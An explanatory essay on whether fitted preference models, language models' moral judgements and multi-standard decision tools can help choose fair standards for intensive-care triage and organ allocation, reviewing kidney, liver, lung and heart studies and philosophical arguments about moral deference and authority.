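METHAD follows three of the four principles in a well-known approach to medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's choices. The fourth, justice, covers the fair distribution of resources. Meier and colleagues left it out because they found no agreed theory of justice and because countries' health systems follow different ones. METHAD therefore considers one patient at a time and does not address how to allocate scarce care among patients, which is the purpose of a triage tool.

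### What the fitted models miss

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. Many of the explanations did not fit a simple weighted sum.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise did not count each extra unit equally. One saw no relevant difference between one child losing a parent and two children losing a parent, because the suffering was "enormous in both situations". In the example with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, giving the parent a second child would lower the predicted chance of choosing the childless patient from 62% to 50%, but for this participant the chance should not change. Others gave one fact more or less importance depending on another, for instance by counting children only if they were young.

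People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some participants asked about past drinking because it might show whether a patient would look after the kidney, while others thought patients should answer for how they had lived. Both groups might pass over a heavy drinker, and a model fitted to their choices would treat the two groups alike. But they could disagree about a patient who had certainly stopped drinking, and their earlier choices would not show which group would offer that patient the kidney.

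Four participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how common such changes are. They asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, mixing in other questions and varying the order. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. The answers are therefore least reliable in the hard cases, where a committee would most want help.

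Better models can deal with part of this. For each participant, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fit a separate curve for each fact about the patient, then add up the values. A curve can be flat after the first child, and its shape can depend on another fact about the patient. In one participant's model, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents.

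These models correctly predicted about 90% of the choices held back for testing. An ordinary weighted sum predicted 89% to 90%, so their main advantage is that they show how a person seems to decide, which helps someone who wants to check a model of their own judgement. But the curves do not show why a fact matters to the person, or which answer to trust when the person gives two different answers.

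### Choices left to the designers

Even if a model could predict everyone's answers perfectly, a designer would still have to decide whose answers to use. In the Amsterdam study, the fellows weighed frailty more than four times as heavily against continuing treatment as the specialists did. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the general public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw life support. A designer could even use a language model's answers, which *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares with people's.

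Designers also decide which facts people see. Boerstler and colleagues' first study listed the number of serious crimes each patient had committed, which invited people to take crime into account. When Freedman and colleagues asked an open question, only 9% of people named criminal record as relevant, though the team suspected many more might have said yes if asked directly. In Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' UK survey, most respondents thought past crime should not affect priority for a liver.

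The way a survey asks its question can exclude some standards. Freedman and colleagues asked people to pick one of two patients every time, so someone who believed in equal chances could not ask for a lottery. A planner might conclude from the fitted weights that the public rejects lotteries, even though the survey never offered one. Comparing one patient with one other also cannot show whether a person would give up a favoured patient to save two less favoured ones.

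Disagreement raises another problem. Based on the weights in the kidney study, about 60% of answers would favour a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old who rarely drank, if both were otherwise healthy. If the software had to break a tie between these two, it would choose the 30-year-old every time, and the other 40% of answers would have no influence.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey to build an alternative. The software estimates how weights vary across the population and draws a new set at random for each pair that joins the exchange, rather than using one set throughout, so less common views determine some of the matches. In simulations this method also matched about 62% of patients, but it favoured the most popular kinds of patient less than the single set of weights did.

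Freedman judged the methods by how highly each match ranked in the randomly drawn preferences, from 1 (best) to 8. The median was 3.2 for the new method, 3.7 for the single set of weights and 4.1 with no weights. This is weak evidence that the new method is fairer, because the test scores matches against the same preferences the method used to choose them. When people disagree, the single set of weights lets the majority view prevail each time, while the new method resembles a weighted lottery between views, and the survey answers are consistent with both approaches.

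Prejudice may be the hardest problem. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions so that the software could not learn to use it, but they accept that subtler biases could remain. The risk is greater with records of real decisions, such as past ICU admissions. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest that combining several transplant committees' decisions might reduce the effect of any one committee's biases, though this would not remove a bias that all the committees share.

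Someone has to identify a prejudice before filtering it out. In the kidney study, having five alcoholic drinks a day lowered a young patient's priority more than a past cancer did. Readers may see this as a reasonable judgement about who will look after a kidney, or as a stigma against addiction. The designer needs a view about fairness to decide whether to keep that pattern.

### A fair way of asking

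Defenders can reply that whom to ask, what to tell them and how to count the answers are choices of procedure. People who will never agree on a theory of justice might still agree on a procedure, much as voters accept an election that their side lost. Meier and colleagues cite research in which people cared as much about the fairness of a process as about the fairness of its result, whether or not they agreed with the result.

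The reply has some force, because a rule such as "ask a representative sample and leave out race" is easier to defend to the public than a number for how many years of life equal one child. It also gives people who dislike the result something specific to challenge. But the choice of procedure favours some standards over others. Someone who wants a lottery has good reason to reject a survey that doesn't offer one, and a heavy drinker has good reason to object to a question about drinking. Once people can predict which patients a procedure will favour, they may argue about the procedure just as they argued about the standard.

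Public opinion on learned standards is also divided. In Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of the 172 respondents found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable. They were not asked to compare AI with a human decision-maker, which may have raised the figure. When asked how such a system should work, 40.7% preferred training it on past human decisions and 34.9% preferred programming it with explicit goals, a difference of only ten people. The other 24.4% were neutral.

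People agreed much more about keeping humans in charge. In the same survey, 87.2% thought a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI, and 17 of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviewees wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding discussion to the process, for instance through citizens' assemblies, because people revise their views as they give reasons.

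A learned model may be more useful as a check on a committee than as a replacement for it. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe a system that shows its weights whenever its recommendation differs from the committee's, so that members can examine their own reasoning. They might find that they had overlooked something, or that they had good reason to depart from past decisions. If they wanted to change their priorities, for example to give a neglected group better access to transplants, someone would have to program the new goal explicitly, because the model could not learn it from past decisions.

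## Asking an AI model to judge who should be treated

A model fitted to past decisions can repeat people's priorities, but it cannot show whether those priorities are fair. A general-purpose language model might seem better suited to judging fairness. It has learned from much of what doctors and philosophers have written about triage, and it can compare arguments, answer objections and give reasons. A hospital could describe its patients, or the rival standards, and ask the model what would be right.

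Researchers have mostly tested whether models' answers match people's. These tests show what answers a hospital would get if it asked a model, but a match would not prove that the answers are right.

In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024), a doctor, asked three models which of two patients a clinic should see first and compared their answers on 200 invented pairs with his own. Agreement was between 0.17 and 0.23 on the kappa scale, not far above chance, and no higher than 0.11 on the pairs marked as hard. Giving the models 100 of his decisions as examples did not reliably improve agreement. Kohane did not treat his own choices as the correct ones, since doctors often disagree about such cases.

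### Two patients and one kidney

John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce ran a larger test, using choices that people had faced in earlier research. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, they described two patients who needed the same kidney and asked each model to pick one. The main experiment had 14 scenarios, in which the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis or how many family members depended on them. Nine scenarios varied one of these facts, and five varied more than one. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

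The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since superseded all nine.

When only age or drinking varied, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about dependents. Most people preferred the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to pick the one with fewer. The models also disagreed with one another. In one scenario, they chose between two non-drinkers, an 18-year-old with no dependents and a 32-year-old with two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time.

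Another experiment used the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey. People in that survey generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, but many of the models gave more weight to drinking. With GPT-4o, an otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 72% of comparisons, and an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily won 57%. Some models based their choices almost entirely on one fact. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 consistently chose the lighter drinker.

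These priorities depended partly on what came earlier in the conversation. The researchers normally included each model's earlier answers with the next question. When they removed that history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. A hospital that asked either model for a standard could therefore have got a different one depending on its earlier questions.

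The researchers also used pairs of patients that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to divide opinion. The models agreed with most people on the easy pairs, where more than 90% of people typically agreed, but on the controversial pairs they often chose the patient fewer people had chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained, and less to how long a patient had been waiting. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because a planner who wants to save the most life-years would prefer their answers to the public's.

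### Coin flips and fine-tuning

About 17% of people's answers in the 14 scenarios went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in scenarios of every kind, but the models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

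Someone might choose a coin flip because they cannot decide or because they think equal chances are fair. If a model almost never chooses it, its answers show neither indecision nor support for equal chances. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the spread of a model's answers matters because a hospital would probably put its questions to the same model repeatedly. They are replying to the objection that it may be unfair to compare one model's repeated answers with those of many people, since one person might be just as consistent.

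The researchers also tried to make the models' decisions more like people's by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The examples came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers trained the models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten.

| Model | Correct before, two options | Correct after, two options | Correct before, with coin flip | Correct after, with coin flip |
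|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree trained on the same choices | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning helped every model, but the best one did only about as well as a decision tree, a far simpler program not trained on any writing about ethics. No model could have scored 100%, because people disagreed and the descriptions did not specify whose answer to predict.

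After fine-tuning, the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped one. Fine-tuning is another way of fitting a model to human choices, so even a perfect match would have shown only what those 132 people preferred.

### Newer models and a lottery

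Three of the four researchers later tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got almost the opposite result on coin flips. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who needed a kidney and had the same medical prospects. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs before being diagnosed, but had since stopped. Patient A had no such history. In earlier research, 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. The 12 models chose a coin flip in 83% of trials.

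In a related set of questions, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people did (4.42). But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Some models were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study's results to the choice of patients. The earlier patients differed in age, health or dependents, which many people accept as reasons to prefer one patient, while those in the new scenarios differed only in a past habit. However, the two studies mostly used different models, so the scenarios may not explain all of the change. The wording of the random option mattered less. In a check, five of the models chose "decide randomly" 79% of the time and "flip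 a coin" 74% of the time. Random choices also fell from 83% to 64% when each question came in a fresh conversation.

It is hard to tell which standard these answers support. Someone who believes in equal chances would draw lots between the two patients, but so would someone who wants to save the most lives, because the patients have the same prospects and the lottery only breaks a tie. The answers count against penalising people for past habits, but they are consistent with most of the rival standards for intensive care.

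The researchers also examined the reasoning that some models wrote out before answering. In 97% of the cases where a model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random, the reasoning mentioned that responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable commitment to fair procedure, beyond a habit of avoiding controversial answers. This is weak evidence, because developers train models to avoid discriminatory answers, and that training could also have taught them to cite fairness. A model's written reasoning also may not show what produced its answer.

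### Firm answers where doctors disagree

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues gave 12 models and 25 doctors 50 clinical dilemmas, including some from critical care and transplantation. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options. In 24 of them, neither option was favored by more than 70% of the doctors. The researchers put every case to each model ten times, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. The models' answers were no more likely to vary on the cases that divided the doctors than on the others.

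Each doctor answered only once, so the study cannot show whether an individual doctor would be any less consistent. Priorities vary from doctor to doctor, but a single model used in every hospital would apply its own to every patient. Chandak and colleagues found that most models' priorities fell within the range they saw among doctors, but that the models differed considerably from one another. By choosing a supplier, a health system would therefore also be choosing which priorities to apply.

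*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found more agreement between models, which converged on distributing resources equally, possibly at the expense of patients with more severe disease. In an intensive care dilemma from *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, models were less accepting than people of using one patient's organs to save several others, even though doing so would save more lives.

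Agreement between models would be better evidence if they had reached their answers independently. But they learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so they may make the same mistakes.

### The case for moral advice from AI

Philosophers proposed using AI for moral advice before these models existed. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu describe software that would help people follow their own principles. People often lack relevant facts, favour those close to them or judge similar cases differently when they are tired. The software would gather the facts and apply the user's principles consistently. The idea draws on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial.

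The user of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor supplies the principles, so a triage officer who wanted to save the most lives would get different advice from one who believed in equal chances. The advisor could show both officers that they had been inconsistent, but it would not determine which of them was right.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg propose modeling people's moral judgments and then correcting the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. Their main example is kidney allocation. If people said that race should not matter but it affected their choices, the designers could remove its influence. The corrected model would estimate what people would choose if they were better informed and more impartial. A hospital could compare this estimate with its own decision and reconsider if the two differed.

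Both proposals' arguments can be extended to using a model to find the right standard by reasoning, though neither proposal relies on this. Philosophers test a principle by looking for cases where its implications seem wrong, then revising it. A language model can test far more cases than a person can, and it does not need intensive care itself. It might find a conflict that everyone has missed, or a principle that fits people's firmest judgments better than any existing one.

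One result from Hosseini and colleagues gives this idea some support. They varied whether Patient B could have known that the habit was dangerous. When the patient had no easy access to that information, the models' average rating of the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7. People's average ratings differed by only 0.4 between the two versions. Many philosophers think that ignorance reduces blame if a person could not reasonably have known better. On that view, the models' ratings reflected something that people had neglected. But the models' ratings count as an improvement only if one already accepts that such ignorance reduces blame.

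### Checking a proof and checking a moral argument

Mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI model without trusting the model. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

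A computer could check some moral arguments in the same way. Consider this one:

1. The bed should go to the patient who would gain the most life-years.
2. Patient A would gain the most life-years.
3. So the bed should go to patient A.

A program could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. It could also confirm the logic of an argument that starts from the premise that patients should have equal chances and concludes that a lottery should decide. These checks would not help anyone choose between the two arguments, because the dispute is over the first premise, and facts about survival cannot settle it.

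Triage differs from mathematics, even though both have unproved starting points. Mathematicians share most of their axioms, and someone who rejects an axiom can still agree that a theorem follows from it. In triage, people already agree on what follows if the aim is to maximise life-years, but hospital staff need to know whether that should be the aim.

Tests of moral ability face the same difficulty because they need an answer key. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* bases its test on existing triage protocols rather than the often inconsistent opinions of paid online workers. A good score is useful evidence that a model can apply a protocol, but it cannot show that the model could choose the right one, because the people who wrote the protocols had already chosen the standards.

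Readers can criticize a moral argument by finding a contradiction, a false factual claim or an implication that nobody is willing to accept. Such criticism can eliminate bad standards, and a model that did it well would be valuable. But saving the most lives, saving the most life-years and giving equal chances have all survived decades of it, and each still has defenders who accept its awkward implications.

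### Deferring to a moral expert

If a model were better than people at moral reasoning, a triage officer might do best to follow its advice without understanding it. People often defer like this to doctors and engineers, but many philosophers think that deferring on moral questions is different.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that people should aim for moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why an action is right can explain the reasons and apply them to a new case. A triage officer who only follows a model can do neither. If a family asks why their father lost his ventilator, the officer could repeat the model's explanation but not judge whether it was good.

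David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. If an adviser is more likely to be right, someone who ignores the advice in order to exercise their own judgment increases the chance of wronging somebody else. This reply is persuasive in triage, where the patient would suffer from the officer's mistake. The officer's moral understanding has some value, but hardly enough to outweigh a patient's life.

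Enoch's argument depends on knowing that the adviser is more reliable. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath explains why this is hard to know. People can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but they can't check a moral adviser's record without relying on their own moral judgments. Someone who wants to save the most lives will rate a model highly when it favours patient C, and someone who believes in fair innings will rate it highly when it favours patient A.

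A hospital can avoid much of this problem by asking a model for arguments and ignoring its verdict. Readers can judge an argument's premises and logic without trusting its author. A committee that changed its mind after reading a model's objection would still be using its own judgment, just as it would if a medical student had made the same point.

### Being right and having authority

Even if a model found the right standard, a hospital would still need to justify imposing it on patients who rejected it. David Estlund states the objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to choose his meals.

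The objection is stronger in intensive care because a patient who loses a bed usually cannot go elsewhere. It also applies to human experts, but a model raises further problems. Nobody can question a model at a hearing and hold it responsible for its answer. Its developer can change its answers by retraining it, so obeying the model would give a private company influence over who gets a bed. Lazarus (2026), in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide*, argues that organ allocation must stay accountable to people. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a review of how these models are used in intensive care, puts triage in its highest-risk group and would restrict the use of models for triage to supervised research or pilot schemes.

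Joseph Raz's theory of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), suggests a reply. Raz holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A tired triage officer who would save more lives by following a good score has a reason to follow it, whether or not anyone voted for the score. If a model's judgments about fairness were reliably correct, that could help give the model authority.

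Defenders of this reply can add that choosing a rule for its legitimacy may mean that more patients die. In the Rochester simulation by Herington and colleagues, putting younger age bands first saved 16 more patients per thousand than New York's protocol. If the age-based rule were the right one, a hospital that kept New York's protocol because the public had accepted it would be letting those patients die.

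Raz's theory works best when people share an aim and need help achieving it. Everyone who wants to save the most lives has a reason to follow the tool that saves the most. Someone who believes patients should have equal chances does not think following this tool would help them act on their reasons. The tool might still satisfy Raz's condition if that person were mistaken, but a hospital has no equivalent of a proof checker to find out whether they are.

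Estlund's objection therefore seems right about today's models, but correctness still matters. A committee with the right to decide can still choose a bad standard. If a model produces a sound argument against that standard, the committee has a reason to reconsider it, even though the model has no authority over the committee.

### Realists and anti-realists

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there may be a correct standard for allocating beds that nobody has yet recognised, and a model might be the first to find it. McGrath's puzzle is that deferring to an expert about fairness should then seem as natural as deferring to one about chemistry, but to many people it does not. A realist can answer that moral facts exist but people have no agreed way to tell who knows them.

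Realism does not imply that a model should decide who is treated. A realist can think that there is also a true answer about who may decide, and that it is the public, even when the public chooses a worse standard.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this independent kind, but they don't all expect the same from a model. Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes such as approval and disapproval. On this view, a model could show planners that two of their attitudes conflict, but could not discover which of two consistent sets of attitudes is true.

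Constructivists, whom philosophers often class as anti-realists, think the right standard is the one people would agree to under fair conditions. A model is more useful to them because it might help predict what people would agree to. But someone would first have to say which conditions are fair, for instance whether people may know about their own illnesses when they agree.

An anti-realist could also let a model decide for practical reasons, much as two people might agree to toss a coin without thinking that the toss reveals the right answer. The model's answer would bind people because they had agreed to follow it. A patient who had never agreed could still ask why it applied to them.

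## Showing results under several standards

A hospital that doesn't trust a language model to choose its standard can leave that choice to people and still use software to forecast each patient's outcome. The software then shows who would get the bed under each of several standards, which is called a multi-standard output.

### Rankings side by side

The simplest design prints one ranking per standard. For the four invented patients and one bed, it would look like this.

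| Standard | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest survival benefit | C | D | A | B |
| Most life-years gained | A | D | C | B |
| Sickest first | D | C | A | B |
| Youngest first | A | D | B | C |
| Highest survival with ICU | B | C | A | D |

A lottery doesn't fit in this table because it gives every patient a 25% chance and no rank. Ranks also don't show how far apart the patients are. D's survival benefit is only 4 percentage points higher than A's, while A is ahead of D by 6.5 life-years. A useful display would show these numbers too.

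A tool can also flag cases where the standards agree. The standards in the table disagree about who should get a single bed, but with two beds, the first four would all give one to D. Marking D's bed as settled and asking staff to decide only about the other would still be a mistake for a planner who cares about both survival benefit and life-years.

| Who gets the two beds | Extra expected survivors | Life-years gained |
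|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.89 | 14.0 |
| A and D | 0.64 | 23.5 |
| A and C | 0.85 | 20.5 |

Choosing A and C instead of C and D gives up 0.04 expected survivors and gains 6.5 life-years. Many planners would accept that, and a score that weighted the two measures equally would lead to the same choice, even though each measure alone gives D a bed. A flag is more reliable when the standards agree on the whole group of patients. With three beds, survival benefit, life-years and sickest first all select A, C and D, as does any weighted mix of the first two.

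Counting how many standards favour a patient is even less reliable, because it treats each standard as a vote. A designer could raise patient D's count by listing life-years over 20 years and life-years over 25 years as separate standards.

Some tools already report how robust a recommendation is, but under a single standard. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* (Frej, Roselli and colleagues, 2021) describes free web software that aims to save the most lives. A doctor rates each patient's chance of survival inside and outside the ICU on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", with each step covering a range of 20 percentage points. The software draws many random values from those ranges and calculates how robust each choice is across them. Its index therefore reflects doubt about the forecasts. A choice could remain the recommendation in every draw and still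 be wrong according to someone who wants to save the most life-years.

### Removing dominated options

A tool can shorten the list before anyone chooses. One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every chosen standard and better on at least one. If the standards are survival benefit and life-years, A dominates B because it scores higher on both survival benefit (0.30 against 0.20) and life-years (15.0 against 4.4). C and D also dominate B. None of A, C and D dominates another, so all three remain.

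People can agree to drop B without agreeing how much each measure matters, as long as they agree that these are the right measures. If the list included the chance of survival with intensive care, B could no longer be dropped, because B's 0.90 is the highest of the four. Someone who believes in equal chances would object to dropping anyone.

D stays on the list, although no weighted sum of the two measures ranks D first. This is because D lies well below the straight line from A to C on a graph of life-years against survival benefit. At D's survival benefit of 0.34, the line is at 13.5 life-years, but D gains only 8.5. A tool that offered only a slider for the weight would show users A and C but never D.

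D does get the bed under some other ways of combining the measures. Suppose the planner divides each measure by the highest value in the group, as before, and picks the patient whose lower result is highest. D's lower result is 0.57, compared with 0.55 for A and 0.37 for C, so the planner picks D. The method of combining standards can therefore exclude a patient, as can the choice of standards.

One can defend excluding D when the same choice comes up many times. Over 25 such decisions, always choosing D would add 8.5 expected survivors and 212.5 life-years, while choosing A 20 times and C five times would add 8.75 expected survivors and 327.5 life-years. This defence works for a planner who cares only about those totals, but not for someone who would choose D because D is the patient most likely to die without the bed.

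### Mixing priority lists by lottery

*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole transplant systems. In the model, patients from several regions join waiting lists, organs arrive at random and spoil if nobody can use them, and some patients leave the list before an organ comes. Each policy that ranks patient groups in a fixed order produces one set of results for those groups. There are 24 possible orders for four groups and more than 3.6 million for ten.

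Okada proves that for any other policy, some mixture of fixed orders gives results at least as good for every group. The results of the fixed orders are the corners of the set of achievable results, and the mixtures give the points between them. An algorithm finds a good mixture without checking every order. The system can then run the mixture as a single list by drawing a lot once for each patient, at registration. The draw sets the patient's tier on the list, and chance plays no further part in their ranking.

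Showing results under several standards makes it possible to respect a limit that a single ranking might break, such as a rule that no region should do worse by sharing its organs. In one example, a region with plenty of organs joins a region with few organs and many patients. Ranking everyone by medical value alone sends so many organs to the second region that patients in the first do worse on average than if their region had kept its own. But Okada shows that there is always a shared policy that leaves both regions better off, because an organ that suits nobody waiting in one region may suit someone in the other.

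The method makes the strong assumptions that there is one type of organ, that every waiting patient has the same chance of being compatible with it, and that patients in every group leave the list at the same rate. Okada describes the model as a benchmark and does not know how to recover the full result without them. The gain from sharing organs that would otherwise be wasted doesn't depend on these assumptions.

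*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes a related criticism of heart transplant policies that give each patient one score, calling them "overly restrictive".

### Trade-off curves

For planners comparing hundreds of policies, a trade-off curve is more useful than a list. It plots two outcomes against each other, such as deaths on the waiting list and the distance organs travel. To draw it, researchers set a limit on distance, search for the policy with the fewest deaths within that limit, and repeat the search with other limits. The curve consists of the policies that can't be improved on one outcome without doing worse on the other.

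Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, did this for American livers, using patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011. They simulated several families of rules, including fixed districts and circles around the donor hospital. One family ranks most patients by a simple score:

Score = MELD − λ × distance to the donor hospital

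λ is the number of MELD points a patient loses for each mile from the donated liver. If λ were 0.02, a patient 250 miles away would lose five points. When λ is zero, distance doesn't count and livers go to the sickest patients in the country. Raising λ keeps more livers near where they were donated. The team's website reports deaths, transplants, travel time and the share of livers transported by air, and breaks down deaths and transplants by age, sex and race.

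The researchers also replaced MELD with their own machine-learning forecast, which prevented an average of 418 deaths a year in simulations under the distribution rules of the time. A better forecast can reduce deaths without making livers travel further, whereas changing λ improves one of these only by worsening the other.

American lung policymakers used such curves to set national policy. *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that lets both experts and people with no technical training explore the outcomes of organ policies. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues) explains how the team applied the method to lungs. The official simulator was too slow to run for every idea a committee might have, so the team ran it in advance on 10,000 random sets of weights, 20 times each, using records of 3,326 donated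 lungs and 6,546 patients. They then fitted simple formulas that predict 47 outcomes from the weights. With these formulas, a computer can find the best weights for a given aim in seconds.

Other weights would have led to fewer deaths on the waiting list than the policy then in force, without moving lungs any further. The curve bent where closeness to the donor hospital had a weight of about 10%. Below that, lungs travelled further but few extra patients survived, and above it deaths rose quickly. The committee chose a weight of 10%. In the simulation, a policy at the bend led to about 118 fewer deaths over two years than the old policy, a fall of roughly 20%.

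Stopping at the bend is convenient, but it is still a value judgment. Someone willing to accept a flight of any length to save one more patient would have chosen a lower weight. The curve also depended on other decisions. The researchers had fixed the weight for children at 20%, given urgency and survival equal weights, and ruled out any policy that widened the gaps between blood types or between height groups. A committee that rejected any of these conditions would have needed a different curve.

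The forecasts behind a curve can also be wrong. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committee used the simulations to help justify a fairly low weight for blood type. OPTN later had to give patients with type O blood more points. The simulator assumed that doctors would accept or decline lungs much as they had under the old policy, and its predictions become less reliable the more a new policy differs from current practice. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, much faster simulator that closely matches national data. Its separate modules make it easier to update when the rules change.

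### Adjustable weights and targets

A committee can explore policies by adjusting the weights, but few people know what a weight of 15% will do to patients. The dashboard that Papalexopoulos and colleagues built for lungs instead lets users choose the outcomes they want, then finds weights to produce them. In one example, the user asked for the fewest deaths, a median journey of no more than 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for children under 12. The resulting weights met all three conditions and cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

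When no policy can meet every target, the software returns the one with the smallest total shortfall. It measures each shortfall as a fraction of the range of simulated results for that outcome. Unless users set their own tolerances, missing the target for deaths by a tenth of its range counts the same as missing the target for distance by a tenth of its range. The default setting can therefore determine how many miles count as much as one death, even though users chose targets to avoid setting weights.

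A slider can also lead users to a bad policy. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a model with one adjustable number, which sets how close a patient must be to the worst-off to receive the same priority. In its health care example, some settings were worse than others for both efficiency and fairness. A well-designed tool would omit or mark those settings.

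How the results are labeled also matters. Economists and engineers often report the "price of fairness", which *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) defines as the share of efficiency lost by choosing a fair solution over the most efficient one. For the four patients, a lottery adds 8.35 life-years on average, compared with 15 for choosing A, so its price of fairness is 44%. The figure depends on what the designer counts as efficiency, and is 37% if that means survival benefit. Someone who thinks patients are owed equal chances would not call the difference a price.

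In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues ask people to compare results instead of weights. Each question shows two possible heart transplant systems. One might give recipients an average of 9.7 extra years of life with 2,324 deaths a year on the waiting list, and the other 10.4 years with 1,632 deaths but fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged areas. The respondent picks one or says the choice is too close to make, and the software chooses the next question to narrow down how much weight that person gives each result.

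The 26 people who finished the survey, recruited from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. Their average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list. The researchers then trained a policy on the average weights and tested it on records from April to December 2019. It gained 10.1 years of life per donor heart, compared with 4.5 under the current policy, and did at least slightly better on every other outcome except distance, with hearts travelling an average of 731 miles instead of 610.

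Averaging respondents' weights gives a single answer and hides how much their values differ. The weights for patients who are biologically hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so at least a few respondents must have cared about these patients far more than the average suggests. A committee could learn more from seeing the best policy for each of several typical respondents.

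### One answer under moral uncertainty

A planner who can't decide between two standards may still need a single answer. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue for treating it much like uncertainty about facts, at least where the rival theories can be compared on one scale. The planner gives each theory a degree of belief, scores every option under each theory, and picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by belief.

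For survival benefit and life-years, the calculation is the same as for a weighted sum. But the weight now represents the planner's confidence that survival benefit is the right standard, rather than the importance of survival benefit in a standard that includes both.

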